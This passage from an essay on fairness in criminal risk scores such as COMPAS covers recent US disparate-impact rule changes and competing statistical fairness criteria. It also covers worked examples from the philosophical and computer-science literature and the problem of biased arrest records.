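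A defendant would have had trouble bringing such a claim against a risk score even before the recent changes. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a racially disproportionate effect alone does not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers programmes that receive federal money, prohibits only intentional discrimination. Federal regulations under Title VI also prohibited practices with discriminatory effects, but in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce them, which left enforcement to the federal government.

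The federal government has since largely withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement. Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give enforcement low priority and re-evaluate their ongoing cases, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*. In a final rule effective December 10, 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations and said it would no longer pursue such claims against recipients of its funds. This change is the most relevant to risk scores because those recipients can include courts and law enforcement agencies.

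Other departments followed in 2026. The Department of Transportation (2026) issued a matching rule in June, and the Education Department rescinded its disparate impact standard in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department did the same in a final rule described in KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

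Employment law has changed less, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII itself. Only Congress or the Supreme Court can remove it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* notes. But the guidelines on how employers should comply are in doubt. The Justice Department declared them unconstitutional in June 2026, and by October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Statistics on unequal effects may still serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

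Chouldechova suggests that separate cutoffs for each race may sometimes be preferable, but they would raise a more serious legal problem than the disparity they are meant to correct. She told ProPublica that to create equal outcomes, "You would have to treat people differently." If the cutoff were 4 for white defendants and 6 for Black defendants, two people who both scored 6 would get different labels because of their race. A court would very probably treat that as a racial classification by the state and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Supreme Court called that standard "daunting" in its 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. The Department of Justice goes further and argues that disparate-impact rules are themselves constitutionally suspect because they push institutions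 to adjust outcomes by race. That is the administration's position, not a court ruling on risk scores.

Race-specific stakes like those in Penn and Patty's first example would face the same objection. A county could instead raise the cutoff for everyone, without classifying anyone by race. Under MinMax, this would roughly halve the gap in months among non-recidivists, but more recidivists of both races would get the minimum penalty.

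## Which equality should give way

Chouldechova's theorem shows that predictive parity and error rate balance conflict when base rates differ, but choosing between them takes a separate argument about what fairness requires. Some writers defend equal error rates. Others hold that a given score should indicate the same risk in every group, or that judges should apply one risk threshold to everyone. These last two positions usually go together, because a single cutoff score corresponds to the same risk for everyone only if the score is calibrated.

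### The case for equal error rates

A score that predicted perfectly would satisfy error rate balance even if base rates differed, because it would make no errors. The gap in false positive rates therefore exists only because the score is uncertain, and the computer scientist Nathan Srebro objects that one group bears the burden of that uncertainty. Equally reliable high-risk labels do little for a Black defendant who will not reoffend if Black defendants like him get those labels twice as often as white defendants who will not reoffend. In 2016 Srebro, Moritz Hardt and Eric Price proposed equal error rates as a criterion for classifiers. They argued that it would shift the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who can respond by improving the predictions.

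The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that equal predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She therefore looks at the ratio of a tool's false positive rate to its false negative rate. For COMPAS at the cutoff of 4, that ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the tool errs towards caution with Black defendants and towards leniency with white defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. She also argues that anti-discrimination law gives designers more room than they assume to use race inside an algorithm, for example in deciding which other facts to rely on for each group. This would make predictions more accurate, which would shrink the disparity.

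Chouldechova makes a weaker claim than either of them. She suggests that letting PPV differ between groups may be preferable in some uses, because unequal error rates lead to unequal penalties. This reason applies where a high score brings harsher treatment.

### The case for equal meaning

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair. He reasons that a judge's threshold for detention reflects how the judge weighs needless detention against a release that leads to a new crime. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60 percent for Black defendants. A judge who detains everyone with an 8 then accepts a 40 percent chance of needless detention for Black defendants and 20 percent for white defendants. Miscalibration thus has the same effect as a lower threshold for one race.

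Long's main example shows why he thinks false positive rates are different. A teacher grades two sections of a course, and in both sections 80 percent of the B grades are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| B grades given | 10 | 20 |
| B grades given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

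Filbert, a student in section 2 whose paper deserved an A but got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in section 1. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to prefer section 1, because the teacher would have graded him the same way there. Long argues that if no member of a group has reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has grounds to call the inequality unfair. If the teacher had graded section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 3 were wrong, its false positive rate would still be only 15 percent. But a B there would be wrong more often, and Filbert would be better off in section 2.

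The argument assumes that Filbert's paper would get the same grade in either section, which the table does not guarantee. A given B has a 20 percent chance of being wrong in both sections, but an A paper has a 10 percent chance of getting a B in one section and a 40 percent chance in the other. Filbert's grade would be the same in both only if the teacher ignores the section and the A papers in section 2 happen to look more like B papers. A teacher who marked down borderline papers because they came from the weaker section could produce the same table, and Filbert would then have a good complaint. COMPAS does not use race, so two people with identical answers get identical scores, which fits Long's reading. But a Black defendant might have had a shorter arrest record if he had been white, and his answers would then have been different.

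Long also imagines a county that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates there would require a higher risk threshold for Black defendants, so some would be refused money that white defendants at the same risk received. This counts against equal false positive rates as a general requirement of fairness, but it does not affect Chouldechova's narrower claim about penalties.

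In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden tests the criteria on a plainly unbiased case. Each person randomly receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor uses the label as the risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

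| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

No other method could predict better, and the predictor doesn't use room assignments. Yet it violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden collects from the literature, all except calibration, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that none of those ten is a necessary condition of fairness, though violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong. Predictive parity is among the ten, so his example weakens the argument from Northpointe's PPV figures as much as the argument from ProPublica's error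 rates. Of the tests that COMPAS's defenders used, only the comparison of rearrest rates at each score is unaffected.

### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, ask which detention rule does the most good. They treat detaining one person as a loss equal to c violent crimes. Detaining someone whose chance of committing a violent crime is p then has an expected benefit of p − c, so the best rule detains everyone whose risk is above c, whatever their race. They prove that the best rule that equalizes false positive rates uses a separate threshold for each race. Unless those thresholds coincide, the county must release some people who are more dangerous than others it detains.

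To compare the rules, they used ProPublica's records on 3,377 Broward defendants and counted only rearrests for violent crime. They trained their own risk model without race. Adding race did not improve its accuracy, which suggests that Hellman's remedy would achieve little with these data. Each rule had to detain 30 percent of defendants. Compared with a single threshold, equalizing false positive rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7 percent, and 14 percent of the people detained would have been released under the single threshold.

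The single threshold also has a drawback. It detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those who had no violent rearrest, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants, a larger ratio than the one ProPublica reported. The calculation also leaves out long-term effects and assumes that detention is equally harmful for everyone. If detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities, as Long thinks plausible, the same reasoning supports a higher threshold for them. The reason for the higher threshold would be that greater harm, and the resulting thresholds might not equalise the error rates.

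### Unequal treatment or unequal risk

Defenders of a single threshold say that a false positive rate is a poor measure of how a decision-maker treats people. It averages over everyone above the cutoff, so it depends on how each group's risks are spread out. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. These defenders think a better test of equal treatment is whether the least risky person detained in each group is equally risky. Hedden's rooms pass that test. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B only because all the coins there have a chance of heads close to 0.5. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with two simulated groups that have the same average risk but different spreads.

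This is a good answer to the charge that a gap in error rates proves unequal treatment. It is a weaker defence of a particular score, because the spread of estimated risk depends on what information the score uses. Unlike a coin's label, a questionnaire about a defendant does not contain everything there is to know about the chances of reoffending.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example of how a designer could discriminate while keeping scores calibrated. Suppose that 20 percent of each race reoffends and a judge detains anyone whose risk is above 30 percent. The designer uses arrest records to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores the records of white defendants and rates them all at 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the judge detains only Black defendants. Comparing false positive rates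 would draw attention to this discrimination, which a calibration check would miss.

The two camps are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. Hellman, Hedden and Long all accept that unequal error rates can be a reason to examine a tool more closely. Long adds that needless detentions may do more harm when they are concentrated in one community, which would be a reason to raise the threshold for detention there. They still disagree with Srebro about whether a gap in error rates matters when it has an innocent explanation. Srebro thinks it does, because the people harmed would not have reoffended. Long replies that a judge cannot know who those people are. A judge who did know, and had to detain some of them anyway, should give them all equal odds of detention. But a judge who knows only their risks can equalise those odds only by holding the two groups to different standards.

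### Coins, people and overlapping groups

Corinna Hertweck and three colleagues accept Hedden's logic but doubt that it matters for real systems. As Hertweck (2023) explains in a summary of their paper, *People are not coins*, anyone can learn a coin's chances by tossing it a thousand times, but a recidivism score has to estimate a person's risk from other people's records. Hertweck and her colleagues argue that the criteria Hedden rejects might still be necessary for predictions of this kind.

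Hedden partly anticipates the objection. He replaces the coins with any calibrated prediction of human behaviour, such as recidivism, and again assigns people to rooms at random. The predictor may still violate the other criteria, yet it treats nobody unjustly because of their room. But random assignment would produce large gaps only by luck, and the gaps would almost disappear in groups of several thousand people, like those in Broward County. A large and lasting gap means that group membership is connected with the facts the score uses. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, shapes people's lives and is a basis of historical oppression. His example establishes that fairness does not always require equal error rates, but leaves open whether it requires them when the groups are races.

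Everyone belongs to many groups, which complicates the claim by calibration's defenders that it makes a score mean the same thing whatever a person's group. In an example from Hu (2024), *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, 80 percent of people with a score of 8 have the predicted outcome, both among Black people and white people and among 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds. But the figure is 92.5 percent for men with that score and 67.5 percent for women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8, has a risk of 80 percent based on her race or her age, 67.5 percent based on her sex, and 70 percent based on all three together. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group.

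Hu's objection weakens the claim that calibration by race protects each individual from misjudgement. Tang and colleagues found that PPV differs between Black men and Black women, which suggests that the problem arises in practice with COMPAS. A defender of calibration can still claim that scores mean the same on average for each race, though Hu thinks this is little comfort to the person being scored. That average equality does rule out a score that systematically overstates the risk of one race. The objection is no reason to prefer equal error rates, since Hu argues that other group averages fail to carry over to individuals for the same reason.

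### What the arrest records can support

All the figures in the dispute compare scores with recorded arrests. Some of the problems with those records come from how ProPublica assembled them. It dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but Barenstein found that it kept 998 who had one. Removing them lowers the base rates and PPVs for both races. The error rates hardly change, because false positive rates involve only non-recidivists and the extra recidivists had similar scores to the other recidivists.

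| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Correcting ProPublica's mistake weakens Northpointe's case more than ProPublica's main finding, which still holds. The gap in PPV grows from about four percentage points to six, and a standard test on the corrected counts gives a p-value of about 0.01, so chance is no longer a good explanation. About half of the white defendants labelled high risk had no new arrest. PPV is still higher for Black defendants, which is the opposite of what we would expect if COMPAS overstated their risk of rearrest.

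A study of how soon people are rearrested points to the same conclusion. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, followed 8,690 Broward defendants from their first release. Among those rated low risk, Black defendants had new arrests sooner and more often than white defendants, with a gap of up to 6.5 percentage points. The gap persisted among people with identical scores. It became statistically detectable after about nine months, once enough arrests had accumulated, but may have begun earlier. The study found no significant difference in the medium-risk and high-risk groups.

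These results count against the claim that COMPAS is calibrated at the low end of the scale. Their implications for fairness depend on the cause. Han and colleagues suggest unequal access to housing, work and support after release as a cause, but also mention differences in enforcement. If the police watch Black defendants more closely, the gap may reflect differences in policing rather than in offending.

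Chouldechova warned in her paper that arrests are an imperfect record of reoffending because some crimes go unsolved. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020) give a way to find out how much this matters. They vary the assumptions about how far arrests misrepresent offending in each group and recalculate the fairness measures. On two criminal justice datasets, they found that even a small bias in the recorded outcomes could put conclusions about fairness in doubt.

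ProPublica's original counts show that even a small racial difference in how often police catch reoffenders might account for the gap in PPV. Suppose the police caught every Black defendant who reoffended but missed 6 percent of white reoffenders, and that the scores of those they missed were distributed like the scores of those they caught. The true PPV would then be 63 percent for both races. If the police missed 23 percent of white reoffenders, the base rates would be equal, but the PPV would be 77 percent for white defendants and still 63 percent for Black defendants. The white false positive rate would be 16 percent. COMPAS would then violate both predictive parity and equal error rates to the disadvantage of Black defendants, and a difference in base rates could no longer explain it. If the police missed a larger share of Black reoffenders than white ones, the correction would be in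 the opposite direction.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) collect evidence that arrests overstate Black offending relative to white offending. They cite a meta-analysis in which Black suspects were more likely than white suspects to be arrested, and survey figures in which Black people made up 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but 29 percent of drug arrests. They conclude that estimates like those of Corbett-Davies and colleagues exaggerate the losses from fairness constraints. In their own test, a model required to rate the same share of each group low risk lost 31 percent of its accuracy for Black people and 5 percent for everyone else. But this was accuracy at predicting arrests, and a model that is worse at predicting arrests might be no worse at predicting crime.

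That is a fair objection to treating the 7 percent figure as a measurement of extra crime, but it does not show that the true increase is zero. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have no record of actual offences either, and a rule that equalises predictions or error rates does not account for how biased the arrests are, so it may correct too much or too little. The drug figures also have limited bearing on an estimate based on violent rearrests. On violence, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai rely partly on studies that adjust for poverty and neighbourhood crime, whereas a judge deciding on release needs to know a defendant's overall risk.

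Long accepts that biased policing probably does make COMPAS unfair, but he attributes the unfairness to miscalibration. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score calibrated to arrests overstates their risk of committing a crime, and a judge who takes it at face value holds them to a lower threshold. Long would correct the risk estimate. Equalising false positive rates would also reduce detention of Black defendants in Broward County, but only because their recorded base rate is higher than that of white defendants. If the police also arrested another group too readily, but its recorded base rate was lower than that of white defendants, equalising the rates would mean detaining more of its members.
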